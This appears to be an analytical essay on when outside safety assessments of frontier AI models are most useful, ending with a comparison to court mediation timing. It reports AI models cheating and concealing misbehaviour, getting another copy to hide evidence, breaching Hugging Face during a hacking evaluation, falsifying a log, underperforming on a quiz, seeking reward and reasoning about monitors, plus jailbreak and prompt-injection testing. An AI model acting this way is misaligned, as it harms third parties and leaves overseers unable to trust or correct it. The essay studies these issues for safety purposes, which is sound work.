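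The case shows that safety findings can still change what a developer does with a finished model. It is weaker evidence against the first premise, which compares early findings with late ones, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with the same evidence halfway through training. The restriction also let Anthropic keep what it had paid to develop. On 9 June it released two more models of the same class: Claude Fable 5, for general use with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners.

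Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended the models for everyone.

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that Amazon had shared its findings with the administration before the order, and that the White House was worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Amazon was not strictly an independent assessor, because it was a partner in Project Glasswing and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The power to act on the findings came entirely from the government.

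Anthropic disputed that the findings justified the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the software flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

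Anthropic may have reacted this way because it was too committed to its product to take bad news seriously, or because it was right. The tests favour the second explanation, although Anthropic chose and ran them itself. Either way, Anthropic withdrew the models because it had to obey the order, not because the evidence alone persuaded it.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had been working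 with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

The size of a decision change is a poor measure of how much good an assessment did. The withdrawal was a very large change, made after deployment, that lasted 19 days and affected a model Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But if Anthropic's tests were sound, the public lost a useful product for almost three weeks over something that other available models could already do.

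In the weeks before launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Amazon's technique was narrower, so it doesn't contradict that result, and Anthropic had warned at launch that people would probably find some techniques of that kind. But the reviewers, Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass has to be before anyone should delay or withdraw a model. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the order.

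### Testing what the public will get

The best reason to test late is that much of a model's safety depends on safeguards the developer adds last. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An assessor who tested that model before the safeguards existed could have learned how dangerous it was without them, but not how easily a member of the public could misuse Fable 5. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch, so even results from a few weeks earlier might have been outdated.

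Late tests can also produce figures that apply directly to the product. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,810 attacks on a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. The attacks hid instructions in material the model would read while working, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer can use that number when deciding whether to let Astra handle email, but would have learned very little from the same test on a half-trained checkpoint.

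This advantage is smaller when assessors receive an older version. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Having both gives assessors time to prepare and lets them check whether their early results still hold. Without both, they have to choose between more time with an early version and very little time with the final one. Assessors who test only the final version also miss any behaviour that was visible earlier in training but has since disappeared.

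A planned release also gives outsiders a specific decision to influence. The government could ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because the company was about to launch it. During a training run, executives may not face a comparable yes-or-no decision.

### Harm before release

The main weakness of late review is that a developer may have been using the model for weeks by the time outsiders finish. OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly inside the company before the outside safety tests were complete, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that they had finished theirs before broad internal use. If those answers are accurate, a developer can complete outside tests before using a model broadly, although xAI and Z.ai may have had less internal use to postpone.

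The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of this danger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its unreleased models caused the incident while the company was measuring their hacking skills. A review just before release would have come too late for Hugging Face. The evaluation was itself a safety measure, because developers need to know how well their models can hack, but finding out can be dangerous if the test environment is not secure.

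A review of the finished product might have missed the problem whenever it took place. OpenAI later tested its public safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. If so, an assessor who examined the customer version with those safeguards could have correctly reported that it was protected against this kind of behaviour. The risk came from how OpenAI ran its models internally, which most product testing doesn't cover.

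METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a month earlier, had given some warning. It noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents inside OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these fairly obvious faults, it would probably catch worse ones too. But METR also worried that later models might learn to evade the monitoring, and thought this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to internal systems. METR's reassurance was about whether OpenAI would detect a dangerous tendency, so the Hugging Face incident does not show that it was wrong, but detection is not enough if the model can act on the tendency before anyone steps in.

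A late review of one model can also serve as an early review of its successor, and METR has tried to use its reviews this way. When it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months. Its worst case for April 2026 was about 13 hours 25 minutes, below the level at which it thought a model could automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control. The 11-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was within the projected limit, but METR doubted that figure, so it is a weak check on the forecast. The method also covers only what models are able to do. METR did not assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was inclined to misbehave, so OpenAI could not have learned from the forecast how later models would act during a hacking test.

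The incident changed OpenAI's behaviour more visibly than most of the reviews had. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. It also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and now restricts the model's use for a period before giving wider internal access.

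METR, an outside group, published its own investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and after the two-week pause had ended. OpenAI had stopped training because of damage to another company. Astra was still in development at that point, so a pause could still change how OpenAI built the model.

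## What assessment during training can find and change

OpenAI paused part of Astra's training only after its models had broken into another company. Outsiders who examine a model during training hope to give the developer a reason to act before anything goes wrong. The argument's second premise is that they can find enough of what matters at that stage.

The most detailed proposal comes from Apollo Research, which wants training-run assessments to become standard practice. The proposal covers only post-training, because Apollo thinks scheming is unlikely to arise in pre-training and doubts that anyone could detect it if it did. The three forms of assessment differ mainly in how much the developer has to reveal.

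| Form | What outsiders see | Secrets at risk | What the developer could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Answers and written reasoning from intermediate versions | Reasoning in bulk, which a rival could use to train its own model | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or watch the rest of the run more closely |
| Data inspection | Example answers, task environments, graders and records of attempts | The data itself, and training methods that fit into a few sentences | Remove bad examples or repair a grader, then repeat the affected training |
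| Process review | A log of warning signs and the developer's responses | Relatively little, if the developer can redact the log | Replace a repair that only hid the problem, and set stricter rules for later ones |

### How each form works

Apollo Research considers remote access to the model strictly more useful for testing checkpoints than sending the developer a fixed set of tests, because an assessor with access can follow up on an odd result. However, it thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests right away. In both cases the assessor needs the model's raw reasoning, possibly a lot of it. Apollo suggests keeping that material on the developer's machines and limiting how much can leave.

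Checkpoint tests cannot establish whether a model misbehaves on its training tasks. If a model schemed during a training task and scored well, the training would have rewarded scheming, and only someone who reads the training records can find that out. The records may also reveal the cause of the misbehavior. A developer can easily remove one bad set of example answers, but not a slight pressure spread across hundreds of task environments. Apollo Research has the impression that developers' staff trace almost every failure to a local fault in the data, and worries that the staff have an incentive to reach that conclusion.

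Limits on copying can protect training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, but not the developer's methods. To make sense of the records, an assessor has to learn how the developer scores attempts and which ones it discards, and can't unlearn this afterwards. Apollo Research therefore proposes starting small. The developer and assessor could inspect only the data used between two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently. They could practise on an old run. Or the assessor could write questions for the developer's software to apply to the data, and receive only the scores.

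Each compromise makes the inspection less useful for changing decisions. A narrow slice helps only if somebody has already noticed that the model's behaviour changed. An old run is safe to share because the developer has moved on from it, so the assessor's findings come too late for that model.

Data inspection might also expose a secret loyalty, such as one that makes a model insert flaws into a rival company's code. Testers of the finished model would have to guess what triggers the behaviour, whereas the training data would probably contain the trigger. Inspection could catch a rogue employee who planted the loyalty, but a company that planted it would be very unlikely to hand over the relevant data.

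Process review examines the combined effect of many small repairs. Suppose engineers notice a model reasoning about how to deceive its users, and they add training examples with nicer-sounding reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but if they do it every time such reasoning appears, they are in effect selecting for reasoning that looks clean, however the model behaves. An outsider could see this pattern in a log of decisions but would probably miss it in any single checkpoint. Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how much repair is too much, so for now a reviewer could count the repairs but couldn't say how many would be unsafe.

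### Why a problem might disappear from view

According to Apollo Research, a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and people cannot follow its reasoning. Further training might create both conditions. Training penalises clumsy misbehaviour, which may make the model honest or only more careful. The model may also write out a new strategy at first and later use it without writing it down, since training often penalises long reasoning. Training on polite answers could soften the wording of whatever reasoning remains, and developers may clean it up further.

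There is some evidence that models do not write down everything relevant. Anthropic examined training episodes from Claude Opus 4.8 with a tool that reads a model's internal activity. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the tool found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

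That is far from showing that a schemer would become undetectable. Apollo Research says nobody has yet seen one emerge in ordinary use. It is very uncertain, but estimates a chance of roughly 50% or more that scheming would be detectable during post-training and much harder to detect afterwards. It is less confident that written evidence would be lost than that behaviour would change. It also accepts that the concern would go away if researchers learned to recognise scheming reliably from a model's internal workings.

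### What changed during o3's training

The best-documented example is o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced its development in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They tested checkpoints of the model in fictional scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's skills, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model records measurements above a required limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log.

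The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on scenarios of this kind. The share stayed at zero on ordinary capability tests. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for the broader category of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain this rise, because in the log scenario metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

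The researchers also compared the last of these checkpoints with the released model:

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a quiz to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Only the log scenario fits Apollo's account of a problem that disappears from view. Even in that scenario, OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its suspicions. In the quiz scenario, metagaming rose, so a late review would have found more of it than an early one. In a third scenario, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

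The rise from 2% to 20.6% measures suspicion of being tested, not scheming, and a model may correctly recognise a test and still behave well. The released o3 occasionally wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test, so OpenAI looked for the origin of this suspicion in training, and the checkpoints helped to explain it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* also reports that the released o3 sometimes deliberately withheld or distorted information in these test environments.

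The open model OLMo 3 changed in a similar way to OpenAI's model. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Written awareness of being tested roughly doubled with the extra training. Outsiders could do this study without requesting access because OLMo's developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training.

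### Reward-seeking across one run

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the same o3 run to find out whether a model was doing what its users and developer wanted or whatever it expected its grader to score highly. The two usually match, so researchers cannot tell them apart by watching the model's normal behaviour.

The team separated them by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents, and trained copies of a checkpoint on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The team then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

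| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The pattern was similar in the scenario about falsifying a log. The team also ran a larger test using trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. It covered four checkpoints, 36 retrained copies of each, and 14 sets of programming tasks. The later checkpoints again followed the grader's preference more often on average, though the trend was weak or unclear on some tasks.

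This is good evidence that an assessor can learn something by studying checkpoints that ordinary tests would miss. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty, and anyone who saw only that result would have judged it favorably.

The timing fits the argument less well, because the gap grew as training went on, and an assessor who examined only the early checkpoint would have found little to worry about. On this evidence, the best time to look for reward-seeking is towards the end of reinforcement learning, when the developer has already spent much of the training budget. The study also left out the safety-trained version of o3 that OpenAI released, so it cannot show that the tendency was hidden in that version. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that reasoning about reward also increased when researchers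 gave safety-trained models more skills training, but the researchers did not investigate this in depth.

The results come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training a model on invented documents may change it in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues revised the method many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that if it found nothing in a new model, nobody would know whether the model was fine or the method had failed. They published in July 2026, long after OpenAI had released o3, so their findings could only help with later models.

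### Faults in the training process

An assessor may have more success looking for plain mistakes. Developers try not to let graders see a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because the model could then learn to keep incriminating reasoning out of it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally let graders see the chain of thought.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the system that calculated rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A smaller error of the same type had already affected Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic screens task environments before training on them, but some problematic ones got through, and the company has not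 measured how well the screening works.

OpenAI found its own error when it built an automatic system to scan earlier training runs. It then showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is a rare public example of something like a process review, though it came after training had ended. Redwood mostly agreed that the error had probably done little damage. It judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

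The remaining doubt was partly about how much training the error had affected. The faulty grader had scored only 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but frontier runs are so large that even a small fraction of one could involve more training than almost all published experiments on the subject. OpenAI knew how much reinforcement learning it had used but left the figure out because it was commercially sensitive. Redwood Research thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the error had taught the models to leave out signs of misaligned goals or other worrying reasoning.

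OpenAI's standard measure of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning had stayed fairly constant throughout. That is reassuring, but it also means an outsider running the same measure on checkpoints would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Someone who checked what information each grader received could have found it fairly easily, and the developer could then have corrected it during the run. This is a better case for outside assessment during training than the o3 results are, because the fault was definite and easy to fix.

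Developers may not need outsiders for this, though. If OpenAI now runs its scanning system during training, an assessor who makes the same check will add little. Anthropic's error lasted through several models, so an outsider might have helped more there. Redwood Research persuaded OpenAI to add missing information to its published analysis, but the affected training had finished by then.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

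A developer that plans to publish a model for download has a strong reason to make some changes during training, because users can run their own copies without any filter the developer puts around the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the model's open release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 did.

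Moonshot made this choice itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the announcement to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American government institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block attacks. This finding may have influenced Moonshot, but that is only a guess. The example is evidence that a developer can reduce a dangerous skill during training, but it doesn't show that an assessor can persuade a developer to do so.

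An assessor might have pushed for deeper cuts. The developer would then have to weigh the safety gain against any loss of ordinary programming ability, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. This is much easier to discuss before the main training than after it, when deeper cuts would require retraining the model.

### Early results that mislead

Kimi also illustrates the main weakness of early tests of ability, which is that people who rely on them can badly underestimate what a model could become. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. The two share the same pre-training, yet without the cuts the score on the hacking test would have risen from 33.3% to 90.5%. Better tools, such as software that lets a model run and debug its own code, can raise scores further.

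An assessor can partly correct for this by giving a checkpoint good tools and some extra training on the dangerous task, then measuring how well it does. The result is closer to the model's potential than a plain test would show, but it doesn't account for methods the developer hasn't invented yet, so assessors still have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

Forecasting could help if a model improves steadily. Moonshot AI reports that each increase in computing for reinforcement learning brought "stable, predictable returns". An assessor could ask a developer for a forecast before the run and compare it with the results at each checkpoint. But steady progress in one skill doesn't reliably predict progress in another. Between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on Moonshot's test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. An assessor watching only that test would have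 missed that the hacking score more than doubled, even with the cuts.

A model's behavioral tendencies are even harder to forecast. The studies of o3 and OLMo both found upward trends within one stage of training, so several checkpoints from the same stage may roughly predict the next one. The trend can break when the developer starts a different kind of training. Between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell sharply in one scenario, barely changed in another and more than doubled in a third.

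This makes false alarms likely. The late o3 checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of the log samples, compared with 0.7% for the released model. If an assessor had urged OpenAI to stop, engineers could have replied that safety training was still to come, and the released model's behavior would have seemed to confirm it. They would probably have taken the next warning less seriously.

Apollo Research sensibly suggests that simple faults don't need an early warning. If a checkpoint uses slurs, testers can easily check whether the final model still does. Early warnings should concern things that are hard to verify at the end. The log scenario falls in between, because the misbehaviour almost vanished but nobody knows why. An assessor could have reported it as a question for OpenAI to answer before release, without asking for a halt. That would have protected the assessor's credibility, though OpenAI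 could put off a question more easily than a warning.

Early tests can also be falsely reassuring. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus. Yet Charnock and colleagues recount that this checkpoint showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Developers might also train against the tests, even without meaning to cheat. Engineers see that a checkpoint failed, write examples of better behaviour and train on them. The score then improves, whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. OpenAI warns of a similar cycle after release, in which a company turns misbehaviour it has caught into new tests and then tries to improve the scores. That cycle could favour models that are good at reasoning about monitoring.

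Assessors can respond by keeping some tests secret and writing new ones for the final model. They can also read the developer's log to see what the developer changed after receiving their results. Both measures require more than the easiest form of assessment, in which assessors send their tests to the developer to run and so cannot keep them secret.

### Whether the work delays release

Apollo Research does not expect assessments during training to delay releases. A pre-deployment review can push back the launch, but assessors can work on checkpoints while training continues. Charnock and colleagues make the same point but cite Apollo for it, so they add little independent support. Apollo is probably right about simple tests, because the checkpoints already exist and a developer can give access to them in much the same way as to a released model.

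Deeper work takes more of the developer's resources. The study of reward-seeking in o3 required retraining 144 copies of the model's checkpoints for the quotation-mark test and others like it. Reading records is also expensive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to Charnock and colleagues. Searching the records of a large training run could easily be as big a job as that incident investigation. Someone at the company also has to arrange access and answer questions, and Apollo Research itself describes developers' alignment teams as already very rushed.

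A slow assessment may also come too late to be useful, because training continues while the assessors work. Suppose, for illustration, that post-training costs $1 million a day and a grader breaks on day 20. If the assessors report on day 25, the developer can return to the day-20 checkpoint and repeat $5 million of training. If they report on day 45, it has to repeat $25 million of training. Even an unbiased developer would be right to consider that cost. A rough answer within a few days could therefore change more than a thorough one a month later.

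Repeating the training takes time as well as money. Testing need not delay release, but some responses to the results can. If an assessor persuades a developer to go back 25 days, the launch will probably slip unless the schedule had spare time. Finding the same fault just before release and fixing it properly would take even longer, though by then the developer might choose to add a filter instead.

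Apollo Research suggests ignoring the release schedule for the first assessments, because most of their value lies in learning how to do them. Developers may find this easier to accept. But if assessors can report whenever they are ready, the company can make its next decision without waiting for their findings.

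## What court programs show about timing

The argument's third premise is that people act more readily on a neutral person's view when it comes early. American civil courts have tried something like this in thousands of disputes, bringing in the neutral person anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year after a lawsuit begins. The usual measure of success is a settlement, an agreement between the two sides that makes a trial unnecessary.

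### From filing to trial

A lawsuit starts when the plaintiff files a complaint with the court. The defendant files an answer, and the judge usually sets a timetable. The two sides then exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Their lawyers request documents, send written questions and take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before the trial. Wissler's *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (2002) cites research in which discovery took up more of lawyers' time than any other activity, while settlement talks took about three hours per case.

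Either side can also file motions, which ask the judge for a ruling. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant usually argues that the complaint has no legal basis even if everything in it is true. In a motion for summary judgment, one side argues that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. Either motion can end the case, so the sides may prefer to wait for the ruling before they bargain.

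If the case survives, it goes to trial, and the loser may appeal, but few cases get that far. In three Ohio courts, Wissler found that 3% of cases sent to mediation (negotiation helped by a neutral person who cannot impose a result) went to trial, compared with 2% of similar cases that the courts did not send. Since nearly all lawsuits end without a trial, a settlement in mediation doesn't necessarily mean that mediation changed either side's decision. The two sides might have reached the same agreement a few months later.

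### An early neutral evaluation session

The court program most like an independent safety assessment is early neutral evaluation, in which an experienced outsider assesses both sides' cases soon after a lawsuit begins. *Early Neutral Evaluation* (Brazil, Kahn and colleagues, 1986) describes an experiment that the federal court for the Northern District of California began in early 1986. The court wanted the two sides to discuss the substance of their dispute early and examine the weaknesses of their own cases, hoping more cases would settle before trial. It planned to test this on about 100 cases over a year.

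The court appoints a respected private lawyer as the evaluator and requires both sides and their lawyers to attend a confidential two-hour session. Each side presents its position. The evaluator helps the lawyers narrow the dispute, assesses the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments and evidence, and gives an opinion of the whole case. The evaluator also helps the two sides plan what information to exchange so they are ready to negotiate.

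The Northern District of California's guide, *Early Neutral Evaluation (ENE)*, lists a "reality check" for clients and lawyers among the goals. It mentions settlement talks only for parties who ask for them. Settlement rates therefore measure only part of what an evaluator might achieve. For example, a plaintiff might drop a hopeless claim after the session but take a stronger one to trial, and the settlement rate would not reflect that change.

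Researchers have studied mediation far more than neutral evaluation, so most of the evidence on timing comes from mediation. Mediation is a less direct test of the premise, because some mediators never give their own view of the case.

### Reasons for and against going early

An early session might work even if neither side is biased, because settling early saves both sides more in legal costs. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and both sides think they have an even chance of winning at trial. If each side still has to spend $20,000 on lawyers to reach a verdict, the plaintiff expects to come away with $30,000 and the defendant expects to pay $70,000, so any settlement between those two figures leaves both better off. Once each side has only $5,000 left to spend, the range shrinks to between $45,000 and $55,000.

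But they also know less at that point. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 80% while the defendant puts it at 30%. If each side has $20,000 left to spend, the plaintiff will not accept less than $60,000 and the defendant will not pay more than $50,000, so they cannot settle. Discovery might bring their estimates closer, but it is expensive. A neutral evaluator might do the same in two hours, which is probably the best argument for an early session.

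Lawyers tend to want some discovery before mediation. *The Movement Toward Early Case Handling in Courts and Private Dispute Resolution* (Lande, 2008) cites a survey, mostly of lawyers, in which 81% thought most mediations should begin after "critical discovery" but before all discovery is complete. The survey did not define "critical discovery", so some respondents may have had quite a late date in mind.

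### Nine courts in Ohio

Wissler's 2002 study covers mediation in nine Ohio courts. Five ran a pilot program throughout the year. The other four held "Settlement Weeks", in which they cut back their ordinary civil business for a week or two and volunteer lawyers mediated several cases each. Between 1992 and 2000, mediators completed questionnaires in 1,730 cases, as did many of the parties and their lawyers, typically before leaving the courthouse. Mediation was free, and nobody faced a financial penalty for failing to settle. Just over half the cases were about injuries from car accidents.

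These sessions were not especially early. The median time from filing to mediation was eight months in the pilot courts and ten and a half months in the Settlement Week courts. Only 6% of the lawyers said discovery had not yet started.

On average across the nine courts, 45% of mediated cases settled fully at mediation. Wissler calculated the correlation (r) between settlement and various case features in each court, then averaged the results. Correlations range from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Wissler suggests reading an r of .10 as a difference of ten percentage points in the settlement rate, such as 50% versus 40%.

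| Feature of the case | r with settlement | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides' positions were closer at the start | .334 | 33 points |
| Fewer months from filing to mediation | .088 | 9 points |
| No motion to dismiss or for summary judgment was pending | .084 | 8 points |
| No other motion was pending | .070 | 7 points |

The average settlement rate was 45%, so if half the sessions counted as early and half as late, a nine-point gap would mean that roughly 49% of the early ones settled, compared with 41% of the late ones. This supports the premise only weakly. The gap was as large as 24 points in one court, while in another the late sessions settled very slightly more often. When Wissler sorted the sessions into four groups, from under six months after filing to over a year, few of the differences between groups were statistically significant. Wissler also tested about thirty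 features for a link with settlement, so one or two would probably have passed the usual significance threshold by chance.

The distance between the two sides' positions mattered much more than timing. Wissler warns that the mediators rated this distance after the session, so a failure to settle may have led them to judge the positions as further apart. But even if hindsight accounts for half of the .334, the remainder is nearly twice the figure for timing.

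The amount of discovery completed had no clear relationship with settlement. This is surprising if early sessions work by reaching people before they have spent much, because much of the spending goes to discovery. Cases with pending motions settled less often, perhaps because people were waiting to learn whether the judge would end the case. If so, a session in month seven, just after a ruling, might be more likely to produce a settlement than one in month five, while the motion was still pending.

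In the four Settlement Week courts, cases were somewhat more likely to settle if the trial was more than three months away. In two of the pilot courts, they were far more likely to settle if it was less than three months away (r ≈ .68). Wissler could not explain the difference. The pilot result is so large that it may reflect how those courts scheduled their cases, but it is not evidence for mediating early.

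### Easy cases leave first

Even the nine-point gap may not come from anything the mediators did. The longer a court waits to hold the session, the more of the easy disputes settle beforehand, so a late mediator sees mostly cases that are hard to settle.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 lawsuits will settle within six months without mediation, and that mediators can settle 40% of the other 80 at any time. A mediator who sees all 100 cases in month three settles the 20 easy ones and 32 of the rest, or 52%. A mediator who starts in month nine sees only the 80 hard cases and settles 32 of them, or 40%. The early sessions have a settlement rate 12 points higher, but 52 cases have settled by month nine either way. This selection effect alone could produce a larger gap than the one in Ohio.

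In the Ohio courts, 18% of the cases referred to mediation never had a session, and about four-fifths of those had settled first. The wait between referral and session in the pilot courts was typically only two and a half months.

The way the pilot courts selected cases may also have hidden some benefit of early mediation. Cases picked at random had their sessions about four months sooner on average than cases that a judge or one of the parties had put forward. They also settled less often, possibly because nobody had picked them as promising. The two distortions have opposite effects, and the published figures do not show which is larger.

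### The problem with measuring speed

Wissler's strongest-looking result on timing is a correlation of .814 between the time from filing to mediation and the time from filing to closure, among cases that did not settle in mediation. Wissler thought it important that the correlation held even for these cases. It seems to suggest that an early session shortens a lawsuit even when it does not settle the case.

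However, the months from filing to mediation are part of the months from filing to closure, so the two figures tend to rise together automatically. Imagine a mediator who has no effect on anything, in a court where slow cases are slow at every stage:

| Case | Filing to session | Session to closure | Filing to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Average | 8 months | 4 months | 12 months |
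| Slow | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |

The correlation between the first column of months and the last is a perfect 1, even though the mediation made no difference. A case that closes in month six cannot have a session in month ten, so late sessions occur only in long cases. Even if the months before a session had no relationship with the months after it, and both varied by the same amount, the correlation between the first part and the total would still be about .71. A correlation of .814 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. For cases that settled in mediation, the correlation was .938, which is unsurprising because the session itself ended the dispute.

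Another of the Ohio results has the same problem. Cases with earlier sessions had fewer motions, but lawyers also have less time to file motions in a case that closes sooner.

Random assignment avoids this problem because it produces two groups that are similar except that the court sent one to mediation. When Wissler compared such groups in the three courts, the mediation cases did not close significantly sooner, and their lawyers did not file fewer motions. Some closing dates were missing or inconsistent, so the comparison of speed is imperfect, but it is more trustworthy than the correlation of .814.

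### Results from other courts

*The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2004) reviewed 27 studies of mediation in general civil courts. Four compared earlier and later sessions. Two found that earlier sessions settled more cases, and the other two found that timing made no difference. One of the two studies that favoured earlier sessions is the Ohio study itself. The other used a very rough measure of timing, separating newer cases from those at least 18 months old.

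Ten studies in the review compared how long cases took with and without mediation. Wissler also lists when nine of these programs held their sessions, so it is possible to check whether the early ones saved more time:

| Usual time from filing to session | Mediated cases closed faster | No difference | Mediated cases closed more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 2 programs | 2 programs | none |
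| 7 to 12 months | 2 programs | 1 program | none |
| A year or more | 1 program | none | 1 program |

There is no obvious pattern. The courts had different judges and caseloads, and many of the studies did not assign cases at random, so other differences could hide an effect of timing, though probably not a large one.

Three of the nine programs come from *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996), a study of six federal court programs by RAND, a research organisation. None of the six significantly changed how long cases took, what they cost, or how satisfied the lawyers were. The only statistically significant result was that cases sent to the programs were more likely to end with a monetary payment. Lawyers and litigants who took part still liked the programs, so participants' approval is a poor guide to whether a neutral person changed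 anything.

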